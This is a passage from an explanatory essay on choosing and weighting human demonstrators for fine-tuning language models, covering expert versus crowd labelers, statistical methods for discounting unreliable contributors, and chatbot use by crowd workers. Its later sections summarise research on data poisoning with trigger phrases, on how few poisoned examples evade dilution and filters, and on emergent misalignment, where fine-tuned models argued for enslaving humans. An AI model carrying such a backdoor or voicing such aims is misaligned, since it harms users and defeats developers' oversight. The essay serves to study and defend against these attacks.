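A human expert could cause the same trouble by including facts the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer over many attempts, with varying example questions in the prompt. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data and tested the model on other questions.

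The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and learning them made it worse at answering the other questions. A simple regression summarised the effect:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the examples are known and half are unknown, and the model learns all of them, predicted accuracy is 36.4%, compared with 44.2% if all of them are known.

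Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Fine-tuning on facts the model sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. An expert's most valuable demonstrations may therefore be about things the model knows only partly. Knowledge that only the expert has might be better placed in pretraining data, or in a document the model can read while answering.

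*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later research which found that models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they saw for unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If those answers stated facts confidently, the model confidently makes things up. An expert who wrote "I don't know" where the model lacks the knowledge might teach it to admit that it doesn't know, but the expert would first have to find out what the model knows.

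### Skipped steps and disagreements

People who have done a task for years often leave out steps that have become obvious to them. A mathematician, for example, may write that a result "follows easily" instead of showing the derivation. An imitator trained on that sentence practices writing the phrase without practicing the derivation. It then has to produce the conclusion in one step, without intermediate lines of its own to build on.

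Patient teachers would probably make better demonstrators than the most brilliant practitioners, because experts tend to shorten their solutions. The mathematics examples that Raghavendra and colleagues used broke each problem into smaller questions and answered them in turn. LIMA reports that in early experiments, beginning an answer by acknowledging the question usually helped, and speculates that this led the model to work step by step. Neither study compared full solutions with shortened ones, so I base this view more on the mechanism than on the data.

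Experts also disagree. If the doctors in a pool are split between two treatments for a condition, the imitator may recommend different ones to two patients who describe it in the same words, and neither patient can tell that asking again might bring different advice. Sampling at a low temperature would give everyone the majority's choice. A developer could instead instruct the doctors to write about both options, without changing whom it hires.

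Experts in a field can disagree about what makes an answer good. When Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of 50 comparisons, crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time and the researchers 78%. The sample is too small to say that the researchers agreed less, and these were preference comparisons rather than demonstrations. Still, the result doesn't suggest that replacing crowd workers with specialists would have produced a more uniform standard.

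There is also little controlled evidence on good judgement about contested matters. LIMA's training set had 13 demonstrations of how to refuse part or all of a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It was more likely to fail when the harmful intent was implicit. No second team wrote refusals for comparison, so we can't learn much from the result about whose judgement would have worked best.

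### How an imitator can beat its demonstrators

The case for learning from a crowd of modest ability depends on averaging. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when an imitator scores higher than the best of the people it learned from. They prove that this can't happen at a temperature of 1 if all demonstrators have equal weight on every input, because the imitator's expected score is then the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote, which can be right more often than any single voter.

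In a chess experiment, researchers trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, giving each model only games between players below a certain rating. The models saw the moves and results but not the ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty.

| Highest rating in the training data | Approximate rating at a temperature of 0.001 | Better than every player it learned from? |
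|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450–1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | No clear gain over its players | No |

The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. It also raised how often the model chose Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the model gives the good move a higher probability than any single blunder.

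Players rated up to 1500 varied less in the moves they chose, so there was less to gain from a vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, while a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The stronger players lack knowledge of better moves, which voting can't supply.

How errors are distributed can matter more than how many there are. For example, two groups of demonstrators might each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. In the first group, the other 60% of answers are spread evenly over six different mistakes. In the second, everyone who is wrong makes the same mistake.

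| Sampling temperature | Right answers, six different mistakes | Right answers, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two groups are equally skilled, but at a temperature near zero, one produces a perfect imitator and the other a useless one. Popular misconceptions are like the second group's mistake. If most people believe the same false thing about medicine, hiring ten times as many of them only makes the imitator more likely to repeat it. A few physicians who know the right answer would help, provided that their answers outweigh everyone else's in the mixture on medical questions.

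Zhang and colleagues also prove that averaging can let an imitator beat a single demonstrator who usually gives the best answer but sometimes makes a random mistake. A crowd has a further advantage when its members know different things. If one person understands tax and another understands plumbing, and each guesses at random outside their own subject, the imitator can become good at both. Zhang and colleagues note that averaging removes errors but does not create solutions that no human expert could reach.

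### The market for specialists

Developers have bought much more specialist labour since 2024. Gudibande and colleagues paid their crowd workers about $15 an hour in 2023. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, said the same month that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. A month earlier, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 generalist annotators while planning to expand its team of specialist "tutors" tenfold.

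Experts also supply material for grading models. A banker's finished spreadsheet can be an example to imitate or a reference for grading a model's own attempt. Specialists also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, which a language model uses to grade answers. For *GDPval* (2025), another OpenAI test, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs and their finished work.

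OpenAI published both as tests rather than as training data, but a developer can also use a rubric's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Karpathy described automatic checking for mathematics and code, and rubrics extend it to fields like medicine or finance. Training this way also avoids part of the problem with copied form, because the model learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to reproduce sentences that rest on knowledge it lacks. The expert's omissions still matter, because if a physician forgets to include a dangerous side effect in the rubric, the model gets no penalty for leaving it out. A model that does the marking may also overrate confident prose as easily as Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers did.

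### Which demonstrator to choose

Specialists are worth their price when most other people would make the same mistake, or when so few people use the correct method that it would lose a vote. They should write out their reasoning and, where possible, work on problems that the model sometimes solves. If a specialist charges $150 an hour and a crowd worker charges $15, the specialist's hour has to be worth ten of the crowd worker's. That is plausible for a difficult tax question, but much less so for a birthday message.

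Crowd workers are the better choice when ordinary people can do the task, different workers make different errors, and the developer needs a wide range of prompts and situations. The imitator should then run at a low temperature or have some way to tell good work from bad. The developer also needs to know which imitator will learn from the demonstrations before choosing who gives them. In robomimic's nut task, plain behavioural cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the two experienced operators, and 52.7% when trained on all 300 from the six operators. When the imitator had memory, training on all 300 gave the better result, 78% compared with 66%.

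To teach tone and layout, I would choose careful writers over people with impressive qualifications, and ask them for a few hundred consistent examples. A single demonstrator, or a few who work alike, may suit a robot task in which differences in speed between demonstrators make imitation harder. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, neither experts nor crowd workers can reliably supply it through fine-tuning, so the developer would do better to improve the pretraining or give the model access to reference material.

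## How can careless or unskilled contributors be found and discounted?

Crowd workers can differ widely in accuracy on the same task. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used an older dataset in which 4,048 crowd workers had judged whether comments on Wikipedia were personal attacks. One worker matched the reference answers 9% of the time and another 100%, on a yes-or-no question where guessing would give 50%. A developer can try to catch poor workers by checking the people themselves, or keep all the work and use statistics to decide how much weight to give each person's answers.

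### Checks on people

OpenAI screened contributors to InstructGPT with a trial task. A trial task shows what applicants can do when a job depends on it, but not how carefully they will work after hundreds of answers. If applicants complete it at home, it may not show who did the work.

Some developers mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work, which can catch people who become careless later. But developers who rely on a short set of these questions will misjudge many workers. If workers must get 16 out of 20 right, about 4% of those who are right 90% of the time will fail, and about 24% of those who are right 70% of the time will pass. Workers who compare notes may also learn to recognise the test questions. The questions also need settled answers, which most writing tasks don't have.

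Comparing workers' answers with their colleagues' requires no answer key, but it penalises people who are right when most others are wrong. Suppose most workers give the same wrong answer to each of 30 questions out of 100 and answer the rest correctly. Someone who answers all 100 correctly agrees with the majority on only 70, so a cutoff of 75% agreement would dismiss them and keep someone who always gives the majority answer, including the 30 mistakes. The cutoff is therefore likely to remove some of the specialists a developer most needs.

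Agreement tests also remove people who disagree because a question has several defensible answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite research on toxic language that treats such disagreement as information to preserve.

Review is the best protection for competent contributors who disagree with the majority, because a reviewer can judge an unusual answer on its merits. But review is slow, so developers usually check only a sample. If 5% of a worker's answers are bad and the reviewer reads ten at random, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are fine. Reviewers can also share a common misconception, or trust a confident tone, as Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers did.

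### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and the workers' accuracy together. It needs several workers to answer each question, and works as follows:

1. Make a first estimate of each answer from the share of votes it received.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy by comparing their answers with those estimates.
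3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate workers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely in advance, a worker with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), known as the log-odds. This is 2.20 for a worker who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time. If the 90% worker says yes and two 60% workers say no, the total is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39 in favour of yes, which means yes has an 80% probability of being correct. A majority vote would have chosen no. Six 60% workers would all have to say no to outvote the 90% worker.

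The method can find these accuracies because more accurate workers agree with others more often. The 90% worker agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, while the two 60% workers agree with each other on 52%. If everyone does better than guessing and their mistakes are independent, only accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce those figures. With unlimited questions, the first round of estimates is 72% for the best worker and 70% for the others. By the sixth round the estimates are 74% and 65%, and eventually they settle at the true values. The weighted answers are then right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

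That result takes a lot of data because the two weaker workers agree only two percentage points more often than chance. Both would have to answer about 2,500 questions for that gap to be two standard errors wide. The method needs fewer questions with better workers or more of them. The full version also estimates a separate error rate for each kind of answer, so it can allow for a worker who often misses personal attacks but rarely reports one that isn't there.

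Dawid and Skene's method goes wrong when bad workers outnumber good ones. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three workers who each labelled every question in ARC, a multiple-choice test. One was right 90% of the time and the other two were right 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A language model scored 26.7% when fine-tuned on the method's answers, 40.9% when fine-tuned on majority votes, and 35.8% when fine-tuned on all the raw labels.

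### Modelling each demonstrator's skill

Demonstrations are harder to check than labels. Two labelers can write equally good bedtime stories with hardly a sentence in common, and a developer often pays for only one answer to each prompt, which leaves nothing to compare. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) explain in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that people steering a robot may never even reach the same situations, because each movement changes what comes next. The best behaviour may also be a mixture of several actions.

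Their method, ILEED, estimates skill while it trains the imitator. It needs to know who gave each demonstration, but not how good anyone is. It assumes that demonstrator i, in situation s, takes action a with probability

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/|A|

π* is the ideal behaviour, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ_i(s) is the demonstrator's skill in that situation, from 0 to 1. The formula treats people as behaving ideally some of the time and choosing at random otherwise. With four possible actions, one of them clearly best, a demonstrator with a skill of 0.6 takes the best one 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. For continuous movements, lower skill means a wider scatter around the ideal movement.

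ILEED lets a person's skill vary by situation, so someone can be rated good at grasping objects and bad at placing them. It learns a list of numbers for each situation, describing which abilities it calls for, and a list for each person, describing how much of each ability they have. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results and converts the total to a skill level between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all these numbers, along with π*, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The finished imitator acts on π* alone. If everyone's skill were 1, the method would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

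Beliaev and colleagues tested varying skill only with simulated demonstrators. They joined three small grid-world tasks into a sequence and used three demonstrators, each an expert at one task. In one test, the demonstrators acted correctly only 10% of the time outside their own task and at random the rest of the time. The best of them scored 0.58, and the imitator scored 0.80. When all three were experts at all three tasks, the imitator did slightly worse than they did, scoring 0.89 to their 0.94.

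With human data, ILEED gave each person a single skill value, because letting it vary did not help. On the nut task from robomimic, ILEED's success rate was about seven percentage points higher than that of behavioural cloning with memory, reaching 46.7% for the two inexperienced operators and 72.7% for the two experienced ones. For all six operators together, both methods scored 78.0%. This is awkward for ILEED, because the full group had the widest range of skill and should have gained the most. In chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the right order of strength without seeing their ratings, although its estimates for the top two groups were almost identical.

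The formula can also treat legitimate variety as error. Suppose there are two actions and every demonstrator takes the first 70% of the time. The ideal behaviour might be a 70/30 mixture, with every demonstrator an expert, or the first action might always be right, with every demonstrator having a skill of 0.4. Both explanations fit that situation equally well, and only evidence from other situations can distinguish between them. If the method wrongly selects the second, the imitator loses a good alternative, much as an agreement test wrongly discounts a competent dissenter.

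### The same idea in language models

Ghiasvand and colleagues adapted the approach to fine-tuning language models. In REALM, the probability that labeler i gives label y to prompt Q is

P(y|Q, i) = β_i P_θ(y|Q) + (1 − β_i)/K

Here P_θ is the language model's own prediction, K is the number of possible labels, and β_i is the labeler's expertise, which the training program learns together with the model. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards every label at full strength. REALM multiplies that push by

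β_i p / (β_i p + (1 − β_i)/K)

where p is the probability the model already gives the label. Suppose there are four labels and the model gives one of them a probability of 5%. If a labeler with an expertise of 0.9 chooses it, the push is 64% of full strength. If a labeler with an expertise of 0.1 chooses it, the push is only 2%. Surprising answers from people who seem unreliable therefore have very little effect.

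Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on real crowd labels, using versions of the language model Flan-T5 with up to 780 million parameters. To get a wide range of quality, they trained on labels from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference answers. The table gives the accuracy of the 250-million-parameter model when trained on all of those workers' labels.

| Training labels | Personal attacks | Toxic comments | Emotions |
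|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, equal weight | 84.6% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Dawid–Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% | 60.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 61.5% |
| Reference answers | 96.3% | 74.4% | 70.2% |

REALM made no difference on the emotion data, which trained raters of similar quality had labelled. Estimating expertise probably adds little if a developer's screening has already produced a team of similar skill. The gains on the other datasets would probably be smaller with an ordinary sample of workers, because this sample left out those of middling skill. REALM also works when each item has only one label, which makes voting impossible. Here it scored 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

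The largest gains came from simulations and are less informative. On a test with two options per question, REALM raised a model's accuracy from 26% to 76%. But two of the three simulated workers were right only 10% of the time, so most of the labels were wrong, and ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to give the wrong answer. Few real groups of workers would be that inaccurate.

REALM only handles a fixed list of labels, so it has not solved the problem for written demonstrations. Its formula needs a description of what an unreliable person does. Choosing at random is a reasonable description for labels, but the equivalent for an essay would be a string of random words, which is nothing like a careless writer's work. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that extending the method to free text would require a different reference distribution.

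### Mistakes that aren't random

Real people tend to make particular mistakes rather than random ones. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, make this objection to ILEED and propose a model in which every demonstrator mixes good behaviour with the same kind of bad behaviour, in different proportions. If α_i is the share of demonstrator i's steps that are good, the distribution of that person's steps is

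α_i × (good steps) + (1 − α_i) × (bad steps)

The training program first learns to predict which demonstrator produced each step. Good steps come more often from skilled people, so the prediction contains information about quality. The program uses this prediction to score every step, sets each demonstrator's α_i to the share of their steps that score above 0.5, and repeats. This sorts the steps into two groups but doesn't show which group is good, so an expert has to check a few steps. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that a single check worked about as well. The imitator then trains in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with the scores as its reward, while the program keeps refining them.

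They tested the method on four simulated bodies learning to move, including a four-legged "ant". Each of six artificial demonstrators supplied 5,000 steps, drawn in different proportions from a fully trained controller and an early version of it. The demonstrators' skill (α_i) ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and was at most 0.15 in the other.

| Training method | Ant's reward, skill 0.1–0.9 | Ant's reward, skill 0.05–0.15 |
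|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 6,085 | 5,932 |

Part of this advantage comes from practice in the simulator, which neither behavioural cloning nor ILEED had.

When skill varied widely, the estimates of α_i were off by less than 0.004 on average. When all the demonstrators were unskilled, the estimates were much too high. For the ant, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.25, while the true values ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, although the order was right. Pan and colleagues conclude that having fewer demonstrators makes the estimates worse, but the error did not fall steadily as demonstrators were added. It averaged 0.140 with two demonstrators, 0.058 with four, 0.097 with six and 0.023 with eight. The final reward hardly depended on the number of demonstrators.

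The results depend on conditions that a developer might not have. Pan and colleagues told the program what share of the steps to treat as good during practice, and they set that share to the true average. In the low-skill test, the true average was 10%, and setting the share to 20% instead cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757. The demonstrators also fitted the model's assumptions exactly, because all of their bad steps came from the same controller, whereas six real people would probably each have different bad habits.

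### Removing, down-weighting or tagging

Removing poor demonstrations is simpler than modelling the people who gave them. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) rank robot demonstrations by the path of the robot's hand. A Fourier transform splits the path into slow and fast oscillations, and the metric adds up their power. Sojib and colleagues expect higher totals from clumsy people, who make many sudden corrections. Ranking a dataset takes about ten seconds, compared with at least five hours for the two other ranking methods they tested.

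Discarding the worst-ranked half of each of two datasets before training imitators raised their average success rate from 58% to 74% over eight combinations of dataset, task and type of input. Using human ratings of the operators' skill to choose which half to discard gave 72%. The gains came mostly from the dataset recorded by 15 lay users. In one of its tasks, moving a can, success rose from 31% to 86% when the imitator received positions rather than camera images. In robomimic's nut task with camera images, success fell from 87% to 85%.

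In a further study, five older adults at a retirement facility each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. Sojib and colleagues fine-tuned an existing robot model separately on each person's data. Discarding 40% of the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, with 20 attempts per person.

Sojib and colleagues' metric may work for a different reason than the one they give. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends only on the positions in the recording and the number of time steps, so shuffling the steps into a random order would leave it unchanged, however jerky the path became. Unless their software does something not in the published formula, the metric probably reflects the recording's duration, since clumsy people take longer. Sojib and colleagues compared the metric with path length and jerkiness, but not with duration. Either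 way, it can give a good score to a smooth demonstration that fails at the task.

A developer can also keep poor demonstrations but give them less weight in training. Alternatively, the developer can tag each demonstration with its quality, such as "high" or "low", and set the tag to "high" when people use the system. The chess model Maia-2 similarly takes the player's rating as an input.

In the earlier example, 95 careful people err on 1% of steps and five careless people err on 30%. This example shows how these options differ for an ideal imitator.

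| Treatment of the five careless people | Chance of an error on the first step | Chance of another after one error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them at full weight | 2.45% | 18.8% |
| Give them a tenth of the weight | 1.15% | 5.0% |
| Remove four and miss one | 1.30% | 8.0% |
| Remove or correctly tag all five | 1% | 1% |

Giving careless people lower weights makes the imitator behave like them in fewer runs, but those runs are just as bad. Tags that correctly separate careless people from careful ones prevent such runs. Wrongly tagging a careless person "high" has the same effect as failing to remove that person.

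Tagging and removal are equally good with unlimited data, but when data is limited, tagging lets the imitator still learn from what careless people did right and from situations that only they encountered. However, if every demonstration of some situation is tagged "low", the imitator has no example of what "high" means there and must extrapolate.

The robot experiments suggest that whether to remove or tag poor demonstrations depends on how bad they are. Adding the inexperienced operators' data in robomimic helped an imitator with memory, while discarding half of the lay users' data led to a large improvement. Removal therefore makes most sense for very poor demonstrations, and tagging for mediocre but informative ones. Tagging by a person's skill, as in ILEED and REALM, requires the developer to record who made each contribution.

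### Answers written by chatbots

All of these checks assume that workers do the work themselves. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested this assumption on MTurk for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words and collected 46 different summaries from 44 people. They estimated that language models had helped write between 33% and 46% of the summaries.

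Their estimate came from a classifier they trained specifically for this task. The human examples were abstracts and summaries from a similar MTurk experiment published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and they generated the artificial ones by giving ChatGPT the workers' instructions. The classifier was 99% accurate on examples they had held back. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries as artificial with a probability cutoff of 50%, and 15 with a cutoff of 98%.

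Records of the workers' keystrokes supported the stricter count. Five workers had typed their whole summary, and the classifier marked all five as human. Thirteen summaries contained pasted text but shared little wording with the original abstract, and the classifier marked ten of those as artificial.

The 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate is wide, from 20% to 45%, because it is based on only 46 summaries. Veselovsky and colleagues also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, and the instructions they show did not forbid using it. The estimate therefore can't be applied directly to other kinds of work, or to workers three years later. Still, workers had a clear incentive to use a chatbot, since the pay was $15 an hour at the expected pace of about four minutes per summary, but $120 an hour for someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer after 30 seconds.

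Chatbots weaken most of the usual checks. A worker can use one to pass a trial task or to answer questions with known answers, and a reviewer may like its fluent prose. Chatbots weaken agreement tests even more, because two people who use the same one tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method would give each of its two users a weight of up to 1.39, for a total of 2.77, which is enough to outvote an honest worker who is right 90% of the time. The two votes should have a combined weight of only 1.39, because they both come from the chatbot.

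General-purpose detectors were not much help in 2023. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had made with ChatGPT. Their own classifier did far better, but it needed human examples from before ChatGPT. A developer with a new task has no such examples and would have to get some by watching people write. Keystroke records are easier to collect, but a worker can defeat them by retyping the chatbot's answer.

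## How much damage can a malicious contributor do?

Malicious contributors can plan their bad examples, unlike careless contributors, whose mistakes are usually outweighed by other people's correct answers. Trolls are openly abusive or give wrong answers on purpose. Saboteurs use data poisoning, often adding examples that make the model misbehave only when a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger, appears. Others write bad examples that look competent, such as confident medical advice that would harm anyone who followed it.

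### Trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta simulated trolls in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels rather than demonstrations. Half of the simulated users were helpers who labelled every message correctly, and the rest were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test. Each user supplied about ten messages, and the training set had only 200.

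To find the bad labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all parts but one, and compared its predictions with the labels in the part left out. They could then remove each message whose label disagreed with the prediction, remove every user with too many disagreements, or combine the two. The table gives the final classifier's error rate. Guessing would give 50%, and training on helpers alone gave 4%. The last column shows the results when the trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe.

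| Treatment of the data | Trolls who give wrong labels | Trolls who pass off disguised abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 12% | 28% |
| Remove bad labels with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Judging a person's whole record helps because it combines many weak signs. If the model disagrees with 20% of a helper's labels and 60% of a troll's, removing only those messages would discard a fifth of the helper's work and leave 40% of the troll's. Removing everyone with at least five disagreements in ten messages would discard about 83% of the trolls and only 3% of the helpers. In the experiment, removing users did worse than removing messages when used alone, probably because it also discarded the fifth of the trolls' messages that were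 labelled correctly, and the classifier had little data to begin with.

None of the six methods that Ju and colleagues tried handled disguised abuse better than ordinary training did. They suggest that part of the problem was the lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages. A model can't recognise that a message is mislabelled if it has only seen messages of that kind with the wrong label.

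The researchers also looked at real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowd workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages, scoring each message together with the same user's other messages was a better way to detect bad ones than scoring each message alone. The researchers tested only detection and did not retrain the chatbot.

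Trolls who write demonstrations are probably less dangerous than these figures suggest. If 1% of demonstrators are abusive whatever the prompt, an ideal imitator would be abusive about 1% of the time, and less often at a low sampling temperature. A reviewer can also recognise an insult without expert knowledge.

### Saboteurs

Most early work on poisoning language models dealt with a single task. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisoning some tasks would affect others. They fine-tuned models with up to 11 billion parameters on ten sets of sentiment and toxicity questions, about 5,000 examples in all. They put poisoned examples in five of the sets to make the model treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive.

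With 100 poisoned examples in its training data, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned Bond, averaged over 13 tasks it had not trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. Those 100 examples had wrong labels, which a reviewer could have noticed. When the researchers used only correctly labelled examples, 100 still caused errors on 55.6% of the texts, and 400 raised this to 77.6%.

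Poisoned examples with correct labels could also affect developers who write all the answers themselves. A hostile customer whose prompt went into InstructGPT's demonstration set could not have chosen the answer, but Wan and colleagues point out that this kind of poisoning could still work if the developer supplied the labels.

Their 100 examples made up about 2% of the training data, but there is evidence that larger datasets would not dilute an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was published in October 2025 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

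Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, which was trained on the standard amount of text for its size. They made up 0.00016% for the largest model, because it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

These main experiments used pretraining text, which comes from the web rather than from labelers. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to the case of a hired demonstrator. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

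The mixture formula suggests why dilution fails. If only the saboteur's examples contain the trigger, the saboteur has all the weight once it appears, however many examples everyone else wrote. A low sampling temperature would only make the bad behaviour more certain. A real model still needs enough repetition to learn to connect the trigger with the behaviour, and Souly and colleagues suspect that this takes a certain number of successive training updates on poisoned data.

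The researchers did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more examples. The researchers write that hostile people could infiltrate a contractor workforce that supplies fine-tuning data, but that the practicality of this has been studied less than that of poisoning the web.

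### What a constant number means for screening

Suppose a developer wants a 99% chance that a random sample of its data will include at least one poisoned example. If an attack takes 100 examples out of 13,000, or 0.77%, the developer has to read about 585 examples. If the dataset grew to 1.3 million and an attack still took 0.77% of the data, the saboteur would have to supply 10,000 examples, and the developer would have to read about 600. But if 100 examples were still enough, the developer would have to read about 58,500, and would also have to recognise a poisoned one.

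Automatic filters have a similar problem. In the pretraining experiments, a filter that removes 99% of a saboteur's documents would have stopped someone who supplied 10,000 of them, because the remaining 100 were too few for the attack to work. If the saboteur had supplied 100,000, the filter would have left 1,000, four times as many as the attack needed. A developer therefore has to limit the number of poisoned examples that get through, which a high removal rate doesn't guarantee.

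Malicious documents from different contributors add up to one larger attack only if the contributors work together. If ten saboteurs each contribute 25 documents with a different trigger, the result is ten separate attacks of 25 documents rather than one of 250.

### Bad examples that look competent

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 programming requests with code that had security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for enslaving humans. None of the training examples expressed such views.

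OpenAI researchers repeated and extended this work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o write bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on it. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong training answers caused slightly more of this behaviour than absurdly wrong ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to catch. The effect varies between questions, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven.

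Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits well with the idea of a mixture. Some of the people and characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining are malicious. Harmful advice is more typical of them than of the others, so fine-tuning on it increases their influence on the model and makes the other things they might say more likely too. The researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activations that responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned copies.

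They also measured how much bad data it took to cause misbehaviour, by varying the share of harmful answers in a training set fixed at 6,000 examples. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. In a set of 13,000 demonstrations, 25% would be 3,250, the whole output of ten average InstructGPT labelers, so one person would probably not cause the effect alone. But the researchers caution that 25% is not a safe lower limit, and a model fine-tuned only on health questions may need a smaller amount of bad health advice to misbehave than one trained on everything.

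The share of bad examples may matter here because there is no trigger. When a saboteur uses a trigger, only the bad examples show how to respond to prompts that contain it, while bad health advice competes with good answers to similar questions. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the total was fixed at 6,000 examples, so the number of bad examples rose along with their share.

Wang and colleagues needed little data to reverse the effect of the insecure-code training. By their count, fine-tuning the model on 120 examples of secure code brought misbehaviour down to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%. In a wider set of tests, though, some behaviours did not fully return to normal. The model corrected with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code, so the broad misbehaviour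 seems easier to remove than the insecure coding that led to it.

### Whether human demonstrators could cause it

The bad advice in these experiments came from language models, and attempts to get the same effect from human writing have mostly failed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code from real projects and on people's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The models gave some alarming answers, but mostly when they were becoming incoherent. Among the coherent models, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the pattern linked to malicious characters was not very active.

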